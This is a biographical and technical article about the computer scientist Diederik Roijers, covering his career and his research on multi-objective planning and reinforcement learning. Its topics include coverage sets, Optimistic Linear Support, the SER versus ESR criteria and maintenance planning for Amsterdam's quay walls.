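# Diederik Roijers: career and research in multi-objective decision-making

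## Education, posts and current role

Diederik M. Roijers is a Dutch computer scientist who works on multi-objective decision-making, the study of how a machine, or a person with a machine's help, should choose when several goals conflict. He is a senior researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and also works for the City of Amsterdam. He wrote his doctoral thesis and later a textbook on the subject, and has helped run a workshop series on it.

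Roijers's doctoral thesis gives the example of a computer network that should be fast and use little power. These are its *objectives*, and they conflict. The *agent* makes the decisions, and here it is the program that controls the network. Its *policy* is the rule it follows to choose what to do in each situation. The two main ways to get a policy are planning and reinforcement learning. In *planning*, the program computes a policy from a given model of the network, without trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent has no such model. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) defines it as learning how to behave in an unknown environment from the rewards received. A reward is a number that scores what just happened, and with several objectives the agent receives one such number per objective at each step.

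The *value vector* of a policy lists the results to expect from it, again with one number per objective. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026), which Roijers co-wrote, defines it as $\mathbf{v}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t]$. This is the sum of the reward lists $\mathbf{R}_t$ over time, with later ones counting for less through a factor $\gamma$ below one, averaged over everything that might happen under policy $\pi$. Often neither of two value vectors is obviously better. In a commuting example from *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a lone taxi ride costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while the train costs 5 and takes 30. Written as losses, these are (−20, −10) and (−5, −30). To choose, the traveller needs a *utility function*, which turns each vector into a single number measuring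 how good it is for that person. If cost and time count equally, the taxi is better, scoring −30 to the train's −35. If cost counts double, the train is better, scoring −40 to the taxi's −50. Much of Roijers's research concerns what an agent should do when nobody can write down the utility function in advance.

### Utrecht and the Amsterdam doctorate

Roijers took a master's in Computing Science at Utrecht University, according to the author biography on the site of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, which gives no year. He then spent four years on a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam, funded by the Dutch research council NWO, and defended his 159-page thesis, *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning* (Roijers, 2016), on 24 May 2016. In it, he developed algorithms that return a set of policies to cover the preferences a user might have, where older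 methods return a single best policy.

Biographies differ on who supervised him because a Dutch doctoral candidate has a *promotor*, who carries the formal responsibility, and may also have one or more *copromotors*. *D.M. Roijers, 1985*, the entry in the University of Amsterdam's academic register, lists Max Welling as supervisor (*promotor* in the Dutch version) and Frans Oliehoek and Shimon Whiteson as assistant supervisors (*copromotors*). Of the three, only Welling has the title of professor in the entry.

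Oliehoek and Whiteson, the two copromotors, did more than the word "assistant" suggests. Roijers thanks them as his supervisors. The bookseller's biography and his staff page in Brussels, VUB AI Lab's *Diederik Roijers*, both describe the doctorate as work under Whiteson and Oliehoek, with no mention of Welling. The ideas are best traced to the two copromotors, and the later publications support this. Whiteson co-wrote the textbook with Roijers, and Oliehoek, by then at Delft University of Technology, co-wrote a survey with him in 2023.

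Ann Nowé sat on Roijers's doctoral committee. She had hosted him as a visitor before the defence and hosted him again afterwards, and her AI Lab in Brussels later became his main base.

### Oxford and Brussels

Roijers first worked briefly at the University of Oxford, following Whiteson, who had moved there from Amsterdam in 2015. He was a postdoctoral research assistant in the Department of Computer Science and worked on social robotics, the design of robots that must interact well with people, in a project called TERESA.

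He continued his multi-objective work in the meantime. On 13 June 2016, twenty days after the defence, he and Whiteson gave an afternoon tutorial at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. The slides, *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Whiteson and Roijers, 2016), carry the Oxford affiliation and show that Whiteson covered motivation and concepts, while Roijers covered methods and applications. They based the tutorial on Roijers's thesis and on a survey article they had published in 2013 with Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley.

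The length of the Oxford post is less clear. The bookseller's biography puts it after the doctorate, which would leave a little over four months before his Brussels fellowship began on 1 October 2016. He may well have started before the defence, as people often do, but the biographies give no starting date.

The Brussels fellowship came from the FWO, the Research Foundation Flanders, and its project is the best-documented piece of his early career. VUB AI Lab's *Multi-Objective Decision Making with Guarantees* sets out the plan with a city of about a million people that wants better traffic lights. No setting of the lights gives both the shortest waiting times and the least pollution, so somebody has to make a political choice between them. The project divided the job into steps:

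1. A program simulates different ways of controlling the lights, estimates the value vector of each, and keeps every policy that could turn out to be the best one for some set of preferences.
2. The program then interacts with the decision makers to find out how they weigh waiting against pollution.
3. Once it is clear which policy they prefer, the city puts that policy into operation.

In practice, both of the first two steps get cut short because computing time is limited and officials will answer only so many questions. The "guarantees" in the title refer to this problem. The researchers wanted to guarantee that the city's final policy would be close in utility to the one it would have found with unlimited computing and questions. They also planned to try combining the two steps, so that the program asks questions while it is still computing, and expected this to help most when computing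 time is scarce.

The fellowship research was more applied than the thesis, which was about producing the set of options. The fellowship also covered the people who must choose from that set and the difficulty of learning their preferences.

The project page lists several publications from 2017 as results of the fellowship. They include *Multi-Objective Decision Making*, the textbook with Whiteson, which came out in April; a paper with Luisa Zintgraf and Nowé on an interactive learning method; and a set of benchmark problems made with Vamplew, Zintgraf and others. Roijers also worked on a highway traffic simulator with Manon Legrand, Roxana Rădulescu and Nowé. He has continued to work with several of these people, including Nowé and Vamplew, who are co-authors of the 2026 paper on timescales.

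### Amsterdam, Utrecht and the city

researchportal.be's *Diederik M. Roijers*, his entry in a Belgian research register, shows unbroken membership of the Brussels AI research group from 1 October 2016 to "Today". The entry is undated, but the newest publication on it is from 2024. The Dutch posts therefore overlapped with Brussels in some form, though the extent is hard to judge because membership of a research group can be unpaid. The register also shows one departmental membership ending on 14 May 2020 and a new one starting the next day. That looks like a change of contract, but the entry doesn't list a job before or after it.

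The first of the Dutch posts was an assistant professorship at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, a separate institution from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium. According to the Brussels staff page, Roijers held the Amsterdam job after his FWO fellowship. The September 2019 multi-agent survey by Rădulescu, Roijers and colleagues lists him in the Computational Intelligence group in Amsterdam, and Rădulescu and Nowé in Brussels.

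By 2021 he had moved to HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, again with Brussels as a second affiliation. HU is separate from Utrecht University, where he had studied. An undated profile on the journal publisher Frontiers' website, *Diederik Marijn Roijers*, lists his position at HU as "Lecturer / Senior Lecturer".

The City of Amsterdam first appears among Roijers's affiliations in 2023. In May, Radulescu's *1st Call for Papers for the Multi-Objective Decision Making Workshop* (2023) listed him as an organiser affiliated with the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the City of Amsterdam. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey whose co-authors include Roijers and Oliehoek, gives the same two affiliations for him, using the municipality's Dutch name, Gemeente Amsterdam.

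These sources place him at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 2019, at HU in 2021 and at the city in 2023. The profiles give no start or end date for any of the three posts, so it is unknown whether he left HU for the city or held both jobs for a while.

His work for the municipality is a little better documented. The city publishes student research on its own site, which lists him as a civil servant and a supervisor. He and a colleague, Shayla Jansen, supervised a project that Mishra, a student at Maastricht University, carried out with the city's AI Team, part of its Urban Innovation and R&D department. Openresearch.amsterdam also lists him as the sole supervisor of Kasper Verhavert, who worked with the same team and was a student at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Roijers's other employer. Verhavert used the difference in size between an Amsterdam dataset and its much larger North American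 counterpart to study how far models depend on the quality of data as opposed to the quantity. Neither page gives Roijers's job title, and "civil servant" could mean anything from adviser to head of a team.

### The current role

The best evidence for where Roijers works now is a workshop announcement of 1 April 2026. Rădulescu (2026), in *1st CfP*, lists "Vrije Universiteit Brussel, BE; City of Amsterdam, NL" after his name. The final call, Rădulescu (2026), in *MODeM 2026 at IJCAI-ECAI*, gave the same affiliations on 5 May. By then Roijers had moved from the workshop series' organising committee to its senior advisory committee. The series began online in 2021 and has met in person every year since 2023.

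The committee list is only modest evidence, because organisers do copy such lists from year to year and the 2026 entry matches the 2023 one word for word. But Rădulescu, who has published with Roijers since 2017 and shares the Brussels affiliation, would probably have noticed an outdated entry within three years.

His profile pages give two other accounts of his posts. The Brussels page mentions neither HU nor the city. Its heading calls him a "Post-doctoral researcher", but the text below calls him a "senior researcher". The senior title fits better with the text's mention of supervising doctoral students and belonging to the team for the Flemish AI plan. The Frontiers profile lists Brussels as his primary affiliation and HU as his second, and does not mention the city. Neither page is dated. The simplest explanation is that the Frontiers profile dates from his HU years and was not updated,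 and that the Brussels lab listed the university posts it thought relevant to research.

A paper that Mertens and colleagues presented at the same workshop in August 2026 lists Roijers only as a member of the Brussels AI Lab, with a Brussels e-mail address. This is weak evidence that he has given up his other affiliation, because researchers commonly sign a paper with the institution where they did the work. The two calls from that spring are the latest dated documents that list both affiliations.

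## The doctoral work: solutions for every possible preference

Roijers's doctoral work is about problems with several objectives where the obvious method, merging them into one before planning starts, goes wrong. With that method, a city that cares about travel time and pollution could put a price on each, add the two, and give the total to a standard planning program. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) observed that few researchers in the field had explained when special methods for several objectives are needed.

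Merging takes two steps. The first is to write down the utility function, which the survey and the thesis call a *scalarization function*. The second is to rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single reward number at each step, so that the rewards add up over time to the utility. The survey describes three scenarios in which one of these steps fails or isn't worth taking.

### Three reasons not to merge the objectives

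In the *unknown weights* scenario, the utility function becomes known only after the planning is done. The survey's example is a public transport system that has to pay for its pollution with credits bought on an open market. Both objectives can be converted into money, but the price of credits changes all the time, and the system may be too complex to replan every day. It can be better to compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for any price. Each morning the operator looks up the price and picks a policy from the set. The same approach suits a mining company whose minerals change in price from day to day.

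In the *decision support* scenario, nobody can write the utility function down at any point. Suppose a new train line would speed up travel but block a beautiful view. Someone would have to say how many minutes of travel time the view is worth. One could measure how far house prices fall in the streets that lose the view, and Roijers and colleagues concede that something like this is always possible in principle. But they object that it makes people weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing between real alternatives, especially for a committee whose members disagree. They base this on standard practice in decision analysis, where the analyst presents the alternatives before asking about preferences, rather than on an experiment of their own. So the program should discard the policies that nobody could want and show people the rest.

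In the *known weights* scenario, unlike in the others, the user can state the utility function exactly, but it isn't a weighted sum, so the second step fails. In the survey's example, the user has a target of 3 on both objectives, and the utility function subtracts points mainly for the largest shortfall. A policy that earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next reaches (3, 3) in total, so it hits the target and scores 0. If a program scores the two steps separately, each misses the target by 3 on one objective and gets −1.515, for a total of −3.03. Standard planning methods rely on adding up step scores, so they would badly undervalue this policy. A program could avoid the mistake by tracking everything collected so far, but the number of situations it must consider may then become too large to handle.

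Only the first two scenarios call for a set of policies, and the thesis addresses those two. They are identical for planning, since in both the program has to finish without knowing the weights. The survey also mentions a case where the weights keep changing while the agent is running. Roijers returned to that problem in the 2018 paper on dynamic weights that he wrote with Abels and others.

### Which policies belong in the set

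Most researchers had assumed that the Pareto front was the solution and looked for ways to compute it. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach. They propose a *utility-based approach* instead, which starts from what is known about the user's utility function and derives which policies to keep.

Four policies for a mining company are enough to show the difference. Each value vector gives the expected kilos of two minerals:

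- A yields (10, 0).
- B yields (0, 10).
- C yields (6, 6).
- D yields (8, 2).

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. All four policies are on the front. D, for example, yields more of the second mineral than A and more of the first than C, so neither dominates it.

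Now suppose the company just wants to earn as much as possible. Its utility is then a weighted sum, with the prices as weights. Let $w$ be the weight on the first mineral and $1-w$ the weight on the second, so that D scores $8w + 2(1-w)$. The scores at five weights are:

| Policy | $w=0$ | $w=0.4$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.6$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| B (0, 10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
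| C (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D (8, 2) | 2 | 4.4 | 5 | 5.6 | 8 |

D is never the best option. It comes closest at $w=0.6$, where it is 0.4 below A and C, and testing more weights between these five would not change that. A company that only cares about revenue can ignore D, even though D is on the Pareto front.

A *coverage set* contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. The *convex coverage set*, or CCS, is the coverage set for users whose utility is a weighted sum. Formally, for every list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ it contains a policy $\pi$ such that

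$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \quad \text{for every possible policy } \pi'.$$

Here the CCS is A, B and C. A coverage set needs only one best policy for each list of weights, so it can leave out others that tie with it. For example, if the company tosses a fair coin each day to choose between A and C, it gets (8, 3) on average, which ties with A and C at $w=0.6$. Every other random mix of the two also ties with them at that weight, and the CCS can leave out all of these infinitely many mixes.

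The coin toss also disposes of D in another way, since (8, 3) dominates (8, 2). This is why the CCS is useful even when utility is not a weighted sum. Say the owner has a client who needs 2 kilos of the second mineral, and otherwise wants as much of the first as possible. Out of the four policies, that owner would choose D. But following A on two days out of three and C on the third, in random order, gives 8.67 kilos of the first mineral and 2 of the second on average, which is better still. (Whether the client will accept an average of 2, with nothing at all on most days, is a question the thesis leaves to future work.)

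The full Pareto front, or at least one policy for each distinct value vector on it, is therefore necessary only if the utility function may be something other than a weighted sum *and* the user rules out random mixing. Both can happen; a council, for example, could hardly choose the route of a train line by lottery. But these conditions are narrower than the literature's habit of computing the Pareto front suggests. In *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a 2015 summary of the doctoral project, Roijers also argued that the CCS is typically much easier to compute than the Pareto front.

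### Optimistic Linear Support

Roijers calls *Optimistic Linear Support*, or OLS, the most important contribution of his thesis. It finds the CCS by solving a series of single-objective problems, one for each weight it uses. The hard part is choosing the weights well and deciding when to stop.

Trying evenly spaced weights instead can miss some of the best policies. With the four policies above, a program that tried $w=0$, $\frac{1}{3}$, $\frac{2}{3}$ and 1 would find B, B, A and A. It would miss C, which is best for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and its results would not show that a policy was missing.

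OLS starts by running the single-objective planner at the two extreme weights, which returns A at $w=1$ and B at $w=0$. Knowing only these two policies, the company would use B below $w=0.5$ and A above it. At $w=0.5$, both score 5. OLS looks for new policies at such *corner weights*, where the best known policy changes, because an undiscovered policy could bring the largest improvement there.

How large could it be? Nobody has seen the missing policy, but the earlier results limit what it can look like. The run at $w=1$ proved that no policy yields more than 10 of the first mineral, and the run at $w=0$ proved the same for the second. At best, then, the missing policy yields (10, 10), which would score 10 at the corner and improve on the known policies by 5. This is the "optimistic" part of the name. In general, if the planner has found the best achievable score $V^*(\mathbf{w}_i)$ at each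 tested weight $\mathbf{w}_i$, the bound at a corner $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$\max_{\mathbf{v}} \ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v} \le V^*(\mathbf{w}_i) \ \text{for every tested } \mathbf{w}_i.$$

This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. When there are several corners, OLS goes to the one with the largest possible improvement.

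At $w=0.5$ the planner returns C, which scores 6. C is now the best policy found for weights between 0.4, where it ties with B, and 0.6, where it ties with A. These two weights are the new corners, and the possible improvement is now much smaller. Since no policy scores above 6 at 0.5, the two yields of any policy add up to at most 12. The best policy that could still exist for the corner at 0.6 is therefore (10, 2), which would score 6.8 there, compared with 6 for A and C. By symmetry, the possible improvement at 0.4 is the same. OLS tests both corners, finds nothing that scores above 6, and stops with A, B and C after five runs of the planner.

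It could also have stopped after three runs. At that point the largest possible improvement was 0.8, so whatever the prices were, the company would have lost at most 0.8 by choosing from the set it had. The actual loss would have been zero because the set was already complete, but proving this took two more runs. According to Roijers, earlier methods of this kind could not give such a bound for their intermediate results and were not guaranteed to finish in a finite number of steps.

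OLS can still bound the possible improvement when the planner is only approximate, but only if the planner guarantees how far its answer can be from the best one. This matters because exact planning is infeasible for many realistic problems. Suppose that at $w=0.5$ the planner returned C with a guarantee that no policy scores more than 0.2 higher. The two yields could then add up to as much as 12.4, the most promising policy for the corner at 0.6 would become (10, 2.4), and the possible improvement would rise from 0.8 to 0.96.

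### Inner loops and outer loops

OLS is an *outer-loop* method, meaning it repeatedly calls a single-objective planner without changing it. The thesis also develops *inner-loop* methods, which change the planner so that every calculation handles sets of vectors. These methods replace the addition of two numbers with a *cross-sum*, which is every sum of a vector from one set and a vector from another. They replace taking a maximum with *pruning*, which removes the vectors that cannot be part of the answer.

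If two mine workers can each produce (5, 0), (0, 5) or (3, 3), an inner-loop method forms all nine combinations, which give six different totals: (10, 0), (0, 10), (6, 6), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (3, 8). It then drops (5, 5) because (6, 6) dominates it, and drops (8, 3) and (3, 8) because neither scores higher than all of the remaining three at any weight. An outer-loop method scores the workers' options at a given weight instead of building this list. At $w=0.5$, each worker's options are worth 2.5, 2.5 and 3, so both workers choose (3, 3) and the total is (6, 6). This method stores one number per option, while the inner-loop method stores sets of vectors.

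The same workers show why using the CCS instead of the Pareto front can save computing time. For two workers, the Pareto front has five vectors, the three in the CCS plus (8, 3) and (3, 8). For ten workers it has 21, while the CCS still has three. An inner-loop method uses its whole set in every later calculation, so a smaller set reduces the work each time.

### The experiments

Roijers tested OLS on several kinds of problem and found that it used less memory than the corresponding inner-loop methods and was faster for moderate numbers of objectives.

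The clearest comparison of the two kinds of method uses *coordination graphs*, which describe teams in which each agent's choice affects only a few of the others, as when several mines draw on workers from the same villages. A standard planner for such teams, variable elimination, removes the agents one at a time. For every combination of choices an agent's neighbours might make, it works out the agent's best reply and passes the resulting payoff on to the neighbours. Roijers built both an inner-loop and an outer-loop method from this planner. CMOVE, the inner-loop version, replaces the best reply with a pruned set of vectors, and these sets can accumulate in memory as more agents are removed. VELS, the outer-loop version, is OLS with ordinary variable elimination as its planner.

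Both algorithms come from the same research and share the same core, so comparing them is a fair test of which loop to change. The comparison doesn't by itself show that either one beats other researchers' methods. VELS also has the advantage of being able to stop early with a known error, whereas CMOVE has no complete answer until it has removed the last agent.

The maintenance experiments deal with planning road works, where the authorities want to limit both cost and traffic delays, and where jobs may overrun. Even a single run of the planner can be slow. In *Bounded approximations for linear multi-objective planning under uncertainty*, Roijers and his co-authors therefore proposed an approximate version of OLS that is an *anytime* method, meaning it can stop whenever time runs out and still return a usable set. They also proposed a method that samples weights according to a guess about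 users' likely preferences. They reported that these methods produced optimal or nearly optimal sets orders of magnitude faster than existing techniques. This is probably the most relevant of the results for a planning office, because officials who need a range of alternatives by a deadline can do without proof that the range is complete.

Two nearby weights often lead to similar policies, so it is inefficient that OLS, as described above, plans from scratch each time. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek addressed this in *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs* for *partially observable* problems, in which the agent cannot see the true state of its environment and has to act on its beliefs about it. For example, a robot might hear a noise behind one of two doors and not be sure which.

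Planners for these problems typically store the value of each candidate policy in each possible hidden state. With several objectives, this becomes a table with a row for each state and a column for each objective. OLSAR keeps the tables from earlier runs. When OLS moves to a new weight, the program applies that weight to the old tables, which gives it a set of decent policies with very little computation, and then improves on them. Roijers and colleagues compared OLSAR with alternative methods and with a version of itself that had the reuse switched off, and it did better than all of them on both run time and the quality of the approximation. The comparison with the version without reuse is the most informative because it isolates the effect of reuse.

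### Where the method runs out

The restriction to "moderate numbers of objectives" in the thesis's main claim is important. With two objectives, all the possible weights lie on a line. If the CCS has $n$ policies with different value vectors, OLS needs at most $n$ runs to find them and $n-1$ to confirm that no other policy does better at the corners between them. The mining example took three runs to find the policies and two to confirm them.

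With three objectives the weights fill a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. In the worst case, the number of corners grows roughly as $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ for a CCS of $n$ policies and $d$ objectives, where the brackets mean rounding down. A CCS of 100 policies could therefore have about a hundred corners with two objectives, ten thousand with four, and a million with six. Each corner may require a full run of the planner. The CCS itself also tends to grow with the number of objectives, which slows inner-loop methods too. But they don't have to check corners, so they overtake OLS when there are enough objectives.

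Roijers and colleagues warn that whether a policy belongs in any coverage set can depend on where the process is likely to start. An ordinary planning problem, with one objective, always has a policy that is best from every starting point, but a problem with several objectives may not. A set computed for a normal Monday morning might therefore lack the best policy for the morning after a storm, even if the users' preferences haven't changed.

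Someone must still choose one policy from the set, and a committee with several hundred to consider needs help finding the one it wants. Roijers worked on this problem during his Brussels fellowship.

### The 2017 textbook

Roijers and Whiteson published *Multi-Objective Decision Making* the year after the defence. The book brings the survey and the thesis together for students and other researchers. It starts from the scenarios and the utility-based approach, then shows how to turn a single-objective planner into a multi-objective one by changing either its inner or outer loop. Its application areas are energy, health, and infrastructure and transport. According to the author biography at the bookseller Fishpond, Roijers's research aims to build systems "that assist humans in solving complex problems", which fits the decision support scenario better than the other two.

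The book also extends the thesis's methods from planning to reinforcement learning. The outer loop makes this fairly easy, at least in principle, because OLS does not depend on how the single-objective solver finds its policy, so a learning algorithm can replace the planner. But with most learning algorithms there is no way to tell how far the result is from the best one, and without that information OLS loses its guarantee on the error.

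## Judging the average outcome or each single run

Whether the mining company's client will accept 2 kilos on average depends on whether the client derives utility from the average over many days or from each day separately. Roijers and his co-authors raised this distinction in their 2013 survey, and much of his later work deals with it.

Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the total reward of one run of a policy, with one number per objective, and let $u$ be the utility function. The *scalarised expected return* (SER) averages the outcomes first and then applies the utility function. The *expected scalarised return* (ESR) applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results:

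$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

Suppose utility is the product of two objectives. One policy yields (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance. Its average outcome is (5, 5), so its SER is 25, but every run has a utility of 0, so its ESR is 0. Another policy always yields (3, 3), so its SER and ESR are both 9. A user who judges by the average outcome should choose the first policy, and one who judges each run should choose the second.

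*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses a commuter to illustrate the choice between SER and ESR. SER fits if the employer is flexible, because early days make up for late ones, but ESR fits if the employer fines every late arrival. ESR also fits a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

The two criteria agree when utility is a weighted sum, because the average of weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. OLS therefore needs no change for such users. But the argument that the CCS also serves users with other utility functions, as long as they accept random mixing, holds only under SER. Mixing gives these users a good average outcome, but under ESR their utility depends on the outcome of each run.

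### Why the past matters under ESR

Most planning and learning algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a decision into its immediate reward and the best value obtainable afterwards. The agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option and so cannot change which one is best.

With a non-linear utility function under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the best action can depend on rewards already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example in which utility is the lower of the two reward totals. The agent's first move brings (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance. It then chooses between a final reward of (4, 0) and one of (0, 4). If it already has (4, 0), it should take (0, 4), which brings the total to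 (4, 4) and the utility to 4. If it has (0, 4), it should take (4, 0). But a program that scores only future rewards gives both options a utility of 0, so it cannot tell which is better. Any policy that ignores the first reward chooses wrongly half the time and gets an average utility of 2 instead of 4.

In general, if $\mathbf{R}^-_t$ is the reward accrued before time $t$,

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\mathbf{R}^-_t + \sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^i \mathbf{R}_i\Big)\Big] \;\neq\; u(\mathbf{R}^-_t) + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^i \mathbf{R}_i\Big)\Big].$$

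Adding the accrued reward to the description of the agent's situation fixes this and gives an *augmented state*. In the example, the final choice becomes two separate states, one with (4, 0) in hand and one with (0, 4), and each has its own best action. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) also show how to score each step by the increase in utility that it causes, $u(\mathbf{R}^-_t + \mathbf{r}) - u(\mathbf{R}^-_t)$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is the new reward. A good run in the example earns 0 and then 4. These increases add up to the utility of the whole run, so the Bellman equation works again and a single-objective algorithm can solve the problem.

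Roijers had used augmented states in 2018 in EUPG, a learning algorithm he developed with Denis Steckelmacher and Ann Nowé. EUPG plays out complete runs, adds the reward from before each decision to the reward after it, and applies the utility function to the total.

The survey had warned that tracking past rewards can make a problem too large to handle. If each of fifty steps can add 0 to 4 whole points to each of two objectives, one situation can split into up to 40,401 versions. If rewards can take any value, the number of versions is unlimited, and Kim and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical even when the original problem is small.

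SER can also make planning difficult. In another small example from Kim and colleagues, where utility is the logarithm of the product of the two objectives, the best policy under SER chooses between two extreme actions by coin toss. How good either action is depends on how often the policy takes the other, so a planner cannot improve one decision at a time. Under ESR, the best choice is a middle action that no weighted sum would select, so OLS cannot find it.

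### The practical guide

The guide by Hayes and colleagues has eighteen authors. Conor Hayes and Roxana Rădulescu, who contributed equally, are listed first, and Roijers is listed last. The journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* published it on 13 April 2022, according to a conference abstract by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), which lists Roijers as the corresponding author. The guide is for researchers who know single-objective methods and for practitioners with a real problem to solve. It refers readers to the 2013 survey for more technical material.

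Hayes and colleagues mainly criticise a common practice in which an engineer assigns bonuses and penalties, trains the agent, watches what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. They object that this tries only a few of the possible trade-offs and leaves the engineer to make choices that belong to others, such as a government. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a device that should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results, while the later one tried several utility functions and found better policies. This is only one case, but it shows that an engineer who stops at acceptable behaviour can miss a better policy.

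Their alternative has five steps:

1. Collect everything known about the user's utility, including whether it comes from single runs or from the average.
2. Decide which policies are allowed, and in particular whether they may be random.
3. Work out from this what counts as a solution, such as one policy or a CCS.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that produces it.
5. If the result is a set of policies, design a way for the user to pick one.

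The order matters because most available algorithms assume SER, so someone who starts by choosing an algorithm may adopt SER without noticing. The choice in the second step can also rule out policies with good averages. For a reservoir above a town, for example, nobody should consider a random policy that might open the gates and drain the lake.

The guide also adds three scenarios to the three in the survey. In one, the program learns the user's preferences while it is still learning the task. In another, preferences change over time, as when a new government wants different military equipment. In the third, users review the chosen policy before it is used and may find that the problem needs changing. For example, a city might treat pollution as one objective, see on a map that the chosen traffic plan concentrates it around a school, and then make pollution near schools a separate objective.

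Eleven of the eighteen authors were from three groups that Roijers has worked with repeatedly. Six, including Roijers, were at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, three were in Galway (Hayes, Enda Howley and Patrick Mannion), and two were in Australia (Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley). With so many authors, it is hard to say which passages are his, but the utility-based approach and half of the scenarios come from the survey, on which he was first author.

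### Hayes's doctorate and multi-objective games

When the guide appeared as a preprint in 2021, nobody had defined a coverage set for ESR. Hayes worked on this problem in a doctorate at the University of Galway, supervised by Mannion, Howley and Roijers. The thesis, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022), lists nine papers as sources of its material, and Roijers co-authored all of them.

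The main difficulty is that value vectors no longer contain enough information. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has the same value vector as a certain (5, 5), but if utility is the product of the two values, their ESRs are 0 and 25. Hayes therefore uses *stochastic dominance*, which compares whole distributions of outcomes, and develops algorithms that use it to compute sets of policies. These algorithms work with discrete states and actions, which limits their use on problems with continuous quantities such as water levels.

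Hayes also gives an example with one decision maker, whose utility is the sum of the squares of the two objectives. One lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance. The other gives (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The first lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.02, and the second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19. ESR favours the riskier lottery here because squaring makes the rare 10 so valuable, so whether ESR leads to caution depends on the utility function.

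The distinction also matters in games, where several agents each have their own utility function. Under ESR, replacing every outcome with each player's utility for it gives an ordinary game. A finite game of this kind always has a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Under SER there may be none, as Roijers, Rădulescu and others found in a 2020 analysis. *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as a reason to consider utility before choosing a method. Willem Röpke has also worked on these games, and in 2023 he, Roijers and others proposed a set of policies meant to contain every optimal policy under both criteria.

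### Amsterdam's quay walls

The most concrete application of ESR in Roijers's work comes from his other employer, the City of Amsterdam. The city's historic brick quay walls rest on a wooden floor, which is supported by beams called *kesps* and by wooden poles. The wood decays much faster than the brick, and one wall, at the Grimburgwal, has already collapsed. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (van Remmerden, Kenter and colleagues, 2024) describes a program trained to plan the maintenance of such walls. Van Remmerden was at Eindhoven University of Technology, while Roijers and Maurice Kenter took part for the city, which helped fund the research.

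Their model wall has nine poles, three kesps and a floor, each in one of five conditions from good to failed. Every year for fifty years, the program decides whether to repair, replace or leave each part, and whether to pay for an inspection, which gives over three million possible combinations of decisions a year. Without an inspection, the program gets only a rough indication of each part's condition. In a group of three poles, one failed pole adds a 1% chance of collapse that year, two add 10%, and three add 40%.

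The two objectives are the total cost, on a scale where replacing every part once costs 1, and the probability that the wall collapses within the fifty years. A risk of 1% a year comes to 39.5% over fifty years, not 50%, so the yearly risks can't be added together. The researchers therefore use $\log(1-\rho_t)$ as the reward, where $\rho_t$ is the risk in year $t$. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the wall survives.

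They tested two utility functions, which the results express as scores to keep low:

- The *threshold* score is simply the cost $C$ if the collapse risk is at most 10%. It rises to $3(C+1)$ for a risk between 10% and 20%, and to $5(C+2)$ above that. A plan that costs 1 therefore scores 1, 6 or 15.
- The *FMECA* score is based on a method that Amsterdam's asset managers use (the letters stand for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis). It rates cost and risk separately from 1 to 10 and multiplies the ratings. A plan that costs 1 and carries a 2% risk scores about 3.3 × 1.8 = 5.9.

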